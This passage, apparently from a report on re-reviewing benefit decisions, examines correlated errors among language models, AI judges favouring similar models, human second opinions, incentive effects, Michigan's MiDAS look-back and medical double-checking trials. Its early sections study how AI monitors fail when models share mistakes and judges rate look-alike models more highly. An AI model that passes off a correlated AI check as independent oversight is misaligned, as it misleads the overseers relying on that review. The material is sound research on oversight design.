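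Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common. The joint-miss formula from the previous section gives a correlation *r* of about 0.31, so a second model is still quite useful here, but it isn't fully independent.

Other models also made their own mistakes. About 9% of their false positives came from missing knowledge, usually when they reported that a real feature or tool did not exist. An AI re-reviewer trained before a change in the benefit rules could similarly reject correct payments.

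All of these results are tentative. Song wrote the three papers alone, and they haven't been peer reviewed. The scoring was done by software, which could credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if the finding described the wrong problem. The score for a single fresh review differed between two of the papers, 28.6% in one and 37.6% in the other, mainly because Song had changed the scoring software.

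### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to an exam question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

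Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after the researchers adjusted for shared companies. They found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to the work of a benefits office.

Even unrelated models would pick the same wrong option more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts agreement for how attractive each wrong option is. The adjustment helps explain why models agree, but for an office that wants a re-reviewer to catch errors, a tempting mistake that both models make is as harmful as one they learned from the same training data.

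Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

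One study compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

These were models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so the three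 models' votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

Changing supplier didn't make errors much more independent, since the errors of top models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of Google's models were with one another (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of top models and those of small, freely downloadable ones, so changing to a weaker model helped much more.

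The joint-miss formula gives a rough estimate of how many errors a re-review would catch. Suppose the first judge is right on 92% of 1,000 cases and wrong on the other 80. A second judge of the same accuracy would catch about 74 of the 80 errors if its own errors were unrelated, but only about 32 if the correlation were 0.56. At that correlation, it would also dispute about 32 correct answers. A small model that is right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch about 44 of the 80 errors but dispute about 304 correct answers. The weaker model is the more independent reviewer, but few offices could follow up all of its roughly 348 objections.

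Correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) reports that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. No vote among those models could have produced the right answer to these problems. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

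The direction of the errors also matters for accumulated bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Averaging across the models didn't remove the shared error.

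*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between most models' deviation scores on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model. One pair on one set of tasks is weak evidence, but it's a good reason for an office to measure *r* on its own claims, with planted errors, before choosing a model.

### When an AI judge prefers answers like its own

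An AI re-reviewer may have to assess another model's recommendation. Earlier research found that models used as judges overrate their own output, which suggested using a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough by having nine AI judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues describe this only as a correlation because they couldn't make a model less similar to the judge while keeping its abilities the same.

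Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an AI judge's assessments can be biased without any favouritism. They treated a judge's own answers as the answer key, so another model's answer was marked correct whenever it repeated the judge's mistake. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because correct answers that differed from the judge's were marked wrong.

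If this is the main cause, hiding who wrote a recommendation won't solve the problem. An AI re-reviewer that reads "additional pay" as a monthly payment will approve a recommendation based on that reading, whichever model wrote it. Low confidence won't reliably flag such errors either. In a small exploratory test with 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers, as they would if they were sure of them.

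### When a human re-reviewer asks the same AI system

A human re-reviewer doesn't avoid these shared errors if she consults the AI system that advised the caseworker. Suppose the system is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and the caseworker accepts every recommendation. The re-reviewer has good reason to trust a system that is right 95% of the time, but its advice was wrong on all 50 claims that need correcting. If she asks it again with the same records, it will probably repeat that advice. If she would catch 40 of the 50 errors on her own but follows the system on half of them, she will catch about 20.

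Consulting another company's model would help less than she might expect. If that model were equally accurate and its errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first model's, it would repeat about 29 of the 50 errors, and she might take its agreement as independent confirmation.

It is hard to measure how much people adopt such errors outside the laboratory. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably overstates how similarly the models reasoned, because an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

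Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if people were gradually approaching the truth. This is weak evidence against people importing the models' errors, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. Caseworkers with a monthly target are more like the participants in the experiments on tumour cells and faces, whose judgements did move towards an AI system's.

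Staged disclosure should therefore apply to every AI system the re-reviewer might consult, even one that only summarises the file. A summary that lists the bonus as regular pay passes on the error even if it contains no recommendation.

### Where an AI re-reviewer could still be useful

Shared error makes an AI system a poor replacement for a human re-reviewer, but the office can't afford a human re-review of every claim each month. Song estimates that a fresh review uses about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while the session that produced the work typically uses more than 50,000. That is few enough that the office could have an AI system re-review all 1,000 claims every month. It could also use a new session for each claim, so that a run of stopped payments wouldn't influence the next decision the way it might influence a person's. A model also has no career reason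 to agree with a supervisor, though it may still defer to an earlier conclusion if it sees one.

An AI re-reviewer is probably most useful on claims that no person would otherwise open. In the earlier threshold example, 800 claims had high confidence scores and never went to the human re-reviewer, although 40 were wrong. If an AI re-reviewer caught 40% of those errors, about what the correlation of 0.56 would allow, and wrongly questioned 3% of the sound claims, it would flag 16 errors and about 23 sound claims. A person would then re-review those 39 claims, 41% of which would be wrong, compared with 5% in a random sample of the 800.

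These assumptions may be too optimistic. In Song's experiments, most of what the AI reviewers reported didn't match a planted error, and even Claude and GPT-5.4 together missed 43% of the errors. A benefits office with messier files could get many more false alarms.

The greater danger is that the office may record the AI re-reviewer's approval of the other 761 claims as an independent re-review, which would give the next caseworker one more reason not to reopen them. Those claims still contain 24 errors, so the approval has reduced the error rate only from 5% to about 3%. It would be safer to use the AI re-reviewer only as a trigger and keep the claims it approves in the random sample that a person checks.

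## Settling disagreements, and how people act when they expect a second look

When the re-reviewer and the caseworker disagree about a payment, the office can let either one decide, ask them to confer, or have a third person arbitrate.

Each rule lets through different errors. If the re-reviewer makes the final decision, her own mistakes take effect because nobody checks her. If the caseworker makes it, the surviving errors are mostly the old ones, because she has already approved the disputed figure, perhaps many times. This makes it the worst rule for accumulated bias. Conferring can bring out a fact that one of them overlooked, but it also favours the more senior or more confident person, who may be wrong. An arbitrator brings a fresh judgement, but if she misreads the payslip the way the caseworker did, the two of them will outvote the re-reviewer, who read it correctly.

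Rough numbers help in choosing between them. In the earlier threshold example, 60 of the 200 flagged claims were wrong and the re-reviewer caught 48. Suppose she also wrongly disputes 5% of the 140 sound claims, or seven. She is then right in 48 of 55 disputes, or 87%. In a random sample of 200 claims, she would catch 16 of 20 errors and wrongly dispute nine sound claims, making her right in only 64% of disputes. Suppose also that the caseworker concedes half of all disputes, whoever is right, and that an arbitrator settles 85% of disputes correctly.

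| Who settles the dispute | Errors left in 200 flagged claims | Errors left in 200 random claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no re-review) | 60 | 20 |
| The caseworker | 40 | 17 |
| The re-reviewer | 19 | 13 |
| An arbitrator | 20 | 8 |

Arbitration leaves fewer errors than accepting the re-reviewer's decision only if the arbitrator is right about disputes more often than the re-reviewer is. The arbitrator isn't right more often on flagged claims, so the office would pay for a third opinion and gain nothing. On random claims, arbitration removes five more errors. The table gives all errors equal weight, but an office might reasonably decide that wrongly stopping a payment is worse than wrongly continuing one.

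### What arbitration saves and what it misses

Breast screening has the best data on disagreements, because two people read each scan and cancer registries later show what they missed. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for further tests. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but the actual rate after arbitration was 4.08%.

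Arbitration therefore cancelled about 17,000 recalls. Second readers had added only about 11,600, so the arbitrators must also have cancelled at least 5,400 recalls that first readers wanted. Part of this reduction probably didn't come from disputes. Cooper and colleagues, using data from the same trial, report that some centres also arbitrated scans that both readers wanted to recall, to lower the recall rate. Thirteen centres used a third reader for arbitration, and 33 used a group.

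Screening found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. These were more often ductal carcinoma in situ than the rest (30.5% compared with 22.0%), and the invasive ones were smaller, so they may have been less dangerous on average. Even so, two readers with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader would have alone.

Most of the second readers' objections were false alarms. Their 11,600 extra recalls included the 627 cancers, about one cancer for every 18 recalls. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the 627 would exclude any cancer that an arbitrator wrongly dismissed. In the Netherlands, where either radiologist can recall a woman, objections were right more often. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens, in which the Dutch second readers added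 612 recalls and found 82 cancers among them, or about one in seven. Dutch first readers recalled only 3.0% of women, so radiologists there may have objected only to fairly clear findings. A benefits office can't assume that either ratio applies to its own re-reviewers, so it would have to count how often their objections prove right.

Arbitration can overrule a correct objection. In Norway, two radiologists each score a scan from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they hold a consensus meeting, and they consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) reports on 1,033,870 Norwegian screenings. In 54,447 of them, only one radiologist was suspicious, and recalls from this group led to 1,326 cancer diagnoses, nearly a quarter of all the cancers that screening found. The consensus meetings dismissed 40,312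 screenings, including any that both radiologists had marked but then cleared. Of the dismissed screenings, 117 were followed by interval cancers, 6.5% of all interval cancers in the programme.

Some of those 117 women might have been diagnosed earlier if the suspicious radiologist had prevailed. Others may have had cancers that nobody could have seen at the time. A later study helps to separate these two groups by comparing women whom the meetings dismissed with women whom both radiologists had cleared. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years. The meetings dismissed 30,242 of them, and in 89% of those cases only one radiologist had been suspicious.

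By coincidence, this separate analysis also found 117 interval cancers after dismissal, or 3.9 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women both radiologists had cleared. After adjustment for age and screening history, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9). At the cleared women's rate, the dismissed women would have had about 51 interval cancers. The next screening round found cancer in another 277 dismissed women.

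The excess means that an objection still contains information after colleagues have overruled it. It doesn't prove that the meetings made mistakes, since women with suspicious-looking scans may have a higher risk of cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up for these women. A benefits office could do something similar at little cost by recording overruled objections and sending those claims to a different re-reviewer after three months instead of twelve.

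### When the first decision-maker keeps the last word

Many offices will prefer to treat the re-reviewer's judgement as advice, because that leaves the caseworker responsible for her claims. She then has to weigh an AI recommendation against a person's conflicting advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on this situation, measuring over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct AI advice).

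In a study by Lu and colleagues, online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All saw recommendations from an AI system that was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw a second opinion from a worker who had judged the same reviews earlier without AI. The researchers sorted these earlier workers into three groups, whose judgments had matched the AI system's about 77%, 50% and 30% of the time.

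In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a second opinion appeared beside every recommendation. Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose with all three groups of advisers. With the advisers who usually agreed with the AI system, participants accepted wrong recommendations about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about 6 points more often. Their accuracy didn't change significantly.

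Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI system is right. If it is right 75% of the time, the 12-point improvement applies to a quarter of the cases and adds 3 points of accuracy, while the 6-point deterioration applies to the rest and subtracts about 4.6. With shifts of this size, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the system were right less than about 66% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 5 points. People would probably react differently to a system that good, so the last figure only indicates a risk, but Lu and colleagues also suggest that second opinions may do more harm as AI systems improve.

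Participants seem to have reacted to the disagreement without working out which opinion was right. They followed the AI system less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether the system was right or wrong, but didn't follow the system more when the second opinion agreed with it. Lu and colleagues think people may have used disagreement as a quick sign that the system was unreliable.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants read that it came from another worker and others that it came from a second AI model, but the opinions were the same. The stated source made little difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. The first experiment's finding of no significant change in accuracy may therefore be slightly too favourable.

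In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, second opinions were available only on request. Only 34% to 39% of those with the option ever asked for one. Across all participants, having the option still raised under-reliance but didn't significantly change over-reliance or accuracy. The results were more hopeful for 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from the advisers who usually agreed with the AI system. Lu and colleagues matched them with similar people without the option. The 31 accepted 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 61% for their matches, and didn't reject significantly more of the right advice. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

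This is weak evidence for letting caseworkers decide when they want a second opinion. The comparison was exploratory, and people who choose to ask for help may differ from others in ways that matching on age, education and test scores doesn't capture. Requesters whose advisers usually disagreed with the AI system did become more likely to reject correct advice. Requesters were also poor at judging when they needed help. Those with the more agreeable advisers asked for an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI system got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

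All three experiments also used weak advisers. Each review had only two possible answers, so we can work out from the rates of agreement that the second opinions were correct about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time in the three groups. The second group did little better than chance and the third did worse, while the AI system was right 75% of the time. A competent re-reviewer with the original payslip should do much better. The results are therefore better evidence of how people handle conflicting advice than of whether re-review improves decisions.

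Another difference probably works against the benefits office. Participants hadn't committed to an answer before they saw the second opinion, whereas the caseworker has already renewed the claim and may be reluctant to change her decision. Lu and colleagues recommend showing people the reasons behind a second opinion. If the reviewer writes only "The payment is $60 too low," the caseworker just learns that someone disagrees with her. If the reviewer adds "February's bank statement shows no bonus," she knows which document to open, and so does an arbitrator if she still disagrees.

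### How the expectation of a second look changes the first decision

The calculations so far assume that the caseworker works the same way whether or not someone will re-review her claims. She might take more care because a colleague could find her mistakes, or less because a colleague will fix them. Researchers have found both reactions.

In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) gave advisers a financial reason to mislead. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 301 were filled. The person they advised saw only nine of the dots and won $5 for estimating the number filled to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some advisers knew that the person would also hear from a second adviser, who had no reason to mislead but didn't know the exact number.

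Of the advisers who knew about the second opinion, 78.7% recommended a number at least ten too high, compared with 50.5% of the other advisers. Those who knew exaggerated by an average of 173 dots, compared with 105 for those who didn't. They were also more willing to admit afterwards that they had put their own payoff first. In a second experiment, advisers exaggerated more even when the other person would have to pay for a second opinion and might not get one.

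People still did better with two advisers. In the first experiment, 48% of them came within ten dots of the right answer, compared with 29% of those who had only one. The second adviser's honest estimate more than made up for the first one's extra exaggeration. A benefits office could likewise make fewer errors overall while its caseworkers became less careful, and it wouldn't notice that decline if it looked only at final decisions.

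Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied loan officers at a large bank in Argentina. Each officer managed the bank's relationship with a set of companies and rated their credit risk every month, so a bad rating could reflect badly on the officer's own work. The bank's policy recommended moving a company to a new officer after three years. When officers expected this change, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news.

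Hertzberg and colleagues' 2008 working paper found that during the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies with the second-best rating were no more likely to default than companies with the best one, after adjustment for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the gap in likelihood of default was 28 percentage points.

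The pattern also appeared when a company ended up keeping the same officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from repayment histories and financial statements, didn't follow the pattern. The companies themselves therefore probably weren't changing in the third year.

The officers' careers suggest why. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. The successor's own career didn't suffer if she reported bad news in her first six months. Officers therefore had a reason to hide problems until a successor was likely to find them, and then a stronger reason to report them. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure, didn't change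 their behaviour.

The two findings fit together if people weigh what a bad decision is likely to cost them. For a caseworker, that expected cost is roughly:

chance that the re-reviewer finds the error × chance that the office traces it to her × what it costs her

In the first dots experiment this was close to zero, because the second adviser couldn't prove that the first had exaggerated, and the first adviser would never deal with the same person again. A second opinion then did little except provide an excuse. At the bank, the successor examined the same company, the records showed who had rated it, and the first officer's career suffered.

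Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment varied the chance of exposure, and its results support this explanation. When the second adviser also knew the exact number of dots and cost only 50 cents, first advisers exaggerated by an average of 70 dots. When the second adviser was less well informed, more expensive or both, they exaggerated by an average of 138. The likelihood of exposure reduced exaggeration even though first advisers risked only embarrassment. In a fourth experiment, the prospect of losing future business also reduced the bias.

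A careless caseworker's chance of exposure depends on records as well as on the re-reviewer's skill. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found that rotating loan officers can also harm performance. When the important information rests on personal impressions, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to make an effort. At the benefits office, suppose the re-reviewer catches 80% of errors. If a log shows who entered each income figure and from which document, the office might trace 90% of the errors she catches, and a careless caseworker would face a 72% chance of exposure. If the office could trace only 10% of them, the chance would be 8%.

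None of these studies involved AI recommendations, and their participants faced different temptations. Nobody pays the caseworker to enter the wrong income, but she is tempted to save time by accepting the recommendation, and a promised re-review could easily make that feel safe. Blame is also harder to assign when the AI system suggested the figure, because she can say she followed the system. The log should therefore record what the system recommended and which documents she opened before accepting it.

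The bank's experience also suggests two precautions. Officers hid bad news partly because admitting it hurt them, so the office should let caseworkers correct their own errors without penalty before a re-review. The bank's ratings also improved only as the change of officer approached. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that a claim is due for re-review in December may not look at it properly until November. If the office re-reviews claims in random order and keeps the order secret, she has the same reason to be careful every month.

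### Reopening earlier cases

If the cause of an error could have affected other claims, the office has to find those claims and judge them again. This is called a look-back, and the cause determines which claims to search for. If one caseworker misunderstood the rules on bonuses, the office should search for the claims she handled. If the phrase "additional pay" misleads everyone, it should search for payslips with that phrase, whoever handled them. If the AI system extracted the wrong figure, it should search for every claim that the same version of the software processed. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 claims have a payslip with the misleading phrase. Re-reviewing all 40 would take about half as much work as the 83 re-reviews scheduled in a normal month. Without the look-back, the last of those claims might not be re-reviewed for almost a year.

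Michigan carried out a much larger look-back after its Unemployment Insurance Agency wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS decided many cases without human involvement, so those decisions weren't AI-assisted. Staff took part in other cases, which are more like those at the benefits office.

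The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but that did not help the people it had already penalised. A first review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of all the automatic findings from the period. The agency agreed to examine the remaining cases.

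The State of Michigan later published the results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of these, and the look-back reversed about 34,000 of them (85%). The rate is lower than 93% because the first review covered a different, smaller set of cases. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Most people didn't appeal, even though a false accusation of fraud is a much stronger reason to do so than a missing $60.

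Human involvement reduced the errors, but many remained. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for cases that the computer had identified and staff had then worked on. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the final reversal rate for all cases at nearly 70%, which implies that about four in ten of the cases with staff involvement were wrong. Staff may have received different kinds of cases from those the computer decided alone, so the gap between 85% and four in ten doesn't measure how much they helped.

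In 72% of the interim reversals, the problem was that the agency had averaged quarterly wage information. Spreading a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks can make someone appear to have earned money while they were out of work. A re-reviewer who compared a few cases with the actual pay dates would probably have noticed. With 85% of the computer's findings wrong, the chance that five randomly chosen ones would all have been right is less than one in 10,000, so a single afternoon of re-reviews in 2013 could have shown the agency that it had a serious problem.

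Instead, the agency finished the look-back in August 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. Its own staff did the review, so it lacked independence of interest, although the number of reversals suggests that they weren't simply defending the original findings. Missing evidence was a harder problem. Government Technology reports that MiDAS had judged cases going back as far as 2007. It also quotes a 2014 report in which consultants warned that source documents for older cases the agency had moved into the new system were "often no longer available". An office that plans to reopen old decisions therefore has to keep the original documents for as long as later decisions depend on them.

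## Evidence from second opinions in medicine

Michigan's look-back was worthwhile because most of the decisions it examined were wrong. In an ordinary office most decisions are right, and a re-reviewer who changes some of them may introduce errors as well as correct them. To learn whether re-review helps there, researchers have to compare cases that get a second opinion with similar cases that don't. Hospitals have run large trials of this kind, but none of the three below involved an AI system or followed a case through months of repeated decisions.

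### Cross-checks three times a day

The closest test of re-review at fixed intervals is CHARMED, a trial in six French emergency departments. Emergency doctors often manage patients alone, while patients on hospital wards usually benefit from rounds, meetings and handovers that bring in other doctors. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) describe the trial's design in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*. Each department worked as usual for one ten-day period and used cross-checks for another, in random order, with about a month in between. On cross-check days, a research technician paired up the senior doctors at 11:30 am, 2 pm and 4:30 pm. Each doctor described all their current patients, including the main findings, test results, treatment and plan, and the other doctor commented.

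*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reported adverse events in 54 of 840 randomly sampled patients (6.4%) from the cross-check periods and 90 of 840 (10.7%) from the ordinary ones. This is a relative reduction of 40% (95% confidence interval 12% to 59%), or one fewer patient with an adverse event for every 24 patients. Under the plan, the experts who judged the medical records didn't know which period a patient came from.

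Near misses, which are errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't, accounted for about 23 of the 36 fewer events. Preventable serious events fell from about 35 to about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, point out that the trial was too small to detect a reduction in these events. CHARMED is therefore good evidence that cross-checks reduce errors but weak evidence that they prevent harm. Near misses are also an awkward measure of cross-checks, because whether an error that a colleague caught in time was counted could depend on whether the notes mentioned it.

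It is less clear how the cross-checks worked. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, reports that patients whom doctors had presented to a colleague didn't have significantly fewer adverse events than other patients. The cross-checked patients were sicker, perhaps because sicker patients are more likely to still be there at the next check, so this comparison may understate the benefit of cross-checking. Doctors may also have taken more care with all their patients because they would soon have to explain their plans to a colleague. Freund and colleagues planned to keep a technician in the department during the periods without cross-checks too, so that doctors would always know researchers were looking for errors. This helps to rule out the effect of being observed, but not the effect of expecting a colleague's questions at the next cross-check.

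The cross-checks weren't blind. A typical session covered seven patients in nine minutes, so the second doctor had little more than a minute for each and relied on what the first doctor chose to mention. Freund and colleagues give two sample conversations. In one, a doctor describes a woman with chronic lung disease and plans to admit her for inhaled treatment. The colleague asks about her clinical findings, learns she has a temperature of 38.2°C, and suggests antibiotics and a steroid. In the other, a doctor describes a man with a probable kidney stone, and the colleague says OK and asks for the next patient.

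The misread payslip would probably get the second kind of response. If the caseworker told a colleague that the claimant had a steady income and nothing had changed since last month, the colleague would have no reason to ask for the payslip. A short conversation is better for finding something the first person forgot than for correcting a wrong fact she states confidently.

CHARMED also measured errors over a much shorter time than the benefits office would need. A patient's stay lasts hours, so the trial can't show how much bias builds up between yearly re-reviews. It took place on weekdays in urban teaching hospitals, and the effect of second opinions could differ where doctors already consult each other more, or where no second doctor is available.

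### A second opinion before a caesarean

A particular decision can also trigger a second opinion. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals either to require a second opinion before every non-emergency caesarean or to continue as usual. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 deliveries. The second doctor, who had to be at least as senior as the first, applied evidence-based guidelines and discussed the case with the first doctor. The first doctor kept the final decision.

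Althabe and colleagues hoped to reduce the caesarean rate by 25%. It fell by 7.3% relative to the comparison hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 14.5%), mainly because of a 12.6% fall in caesareans during labour. They found no sign of extra harm to mothers or babies, which suggests that most of the caesareans avoided were unnecessary. However, deaths and serious complications are rare, so even a trial of this size could miss a small increase.

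The second opinions themselves rarely changed a decision. Susan London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that doctors obtained a second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The second doctor agreed 96% of the time, and the first doctor changed the decision in 2% of cases. Before the policy, these hospitals performed about 260 caesareans per 1,000 deliveries. A 7.3% reduction is about 19 fewer, but changing 2% of the decisions would prevent only about five.

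The rest of the reduction may have happened before anyone asked for a second opinion. A doctor who expects to justify a caesarean to a senior colleague may wait longer or decide against it. This would fit the evidence from the Argentine bank, where loan officers reported more accurately when they expected a well-informed successor. The guidelines could also have changed doctors' decisions directly, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the second opinions. The reduction left to explain may also be small, since the confidence interval includes a reduction of five per 1,000 or less.

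Later reviews suggest that the guidelines matter. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, lists guidelines combined with a mandatory second opinion among the few non-clinical measures that reduce caesareans without harming mothers or babies. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which summarises such reviews, concludes that a mandatory second opinion combined instead with a presentation of each case after the operation may have little or no overall effect on caesarean rates.

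A benefits office that counted only overturned decisions could therefore underestimate the effect of its re-reviews. In the Latin American hospitals, that count would have included only about a quarter of the measured effect. To measure the full effect, the office could introduce re-review in half its teams, chosen at random, and have someone outside both groups check a sample of claims from each. It shouldn't limit re-review to one kind of decision, though, as the hospitals did by reviewing decisions to operate but never decisions to wait.

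### Reading scans in the opposite order

If two readers work through the same queue in the same order, they may get tired at the same point and miss the same cancers. That would raise the correlation *r* between their errors, and reversing the queue for one reader would be an easy way to lower it. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea at 46 English breast screening centres with 1,194,147 women. Readers examined scans in batches, typically of about 35 women. For each batch, software randomly assigned the two readers either the same order or opposite orders.

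Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from two fewer to four more cancers detected per 10,000 women. The readers disagreed at similar rates in both groups (3.43% and 3.48%), so there is no sign that their errors became more independent. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

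The idea failed because first readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th scan of a batch as in the first. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first scan to 4.6% at the 40th, which means they raised fewer false alarms as they went on. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. But reversing the order also didn't help in batches that both readers examined later in the day.

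All the women had two readers, so the trial doesn't measure the value of a second reading. It does give the benefits office a reason to check when its errors occur before redesigning the queue to prevent fatigue. Changing the order may still be worthwhile. If re-reviewers, like these readers, are more likely to raise concerns at the start of a session, claimants at the front of the queue will always get the most suspicious reading. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think reversing the order for one reader may have spread recalls more evenly through the batch without changing the total.

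### Fresh eyes on the baby's heartbeat

Monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour may be the medical routine most like a monthly renewal, because staff assess the same case repeatedly. A midwife who has watched a slow change for hours may accept it more readily than someone seeing it for the first time. UK maternity units therefore use "fresh eyes" checks, in which another clinician reviews the monitoring. These checks are recommended every hour when the heartbeat is monitored continuously with a cardiotocograph (CTG), a printed or on-screen trace, and every four hours when staff listen at intervals.

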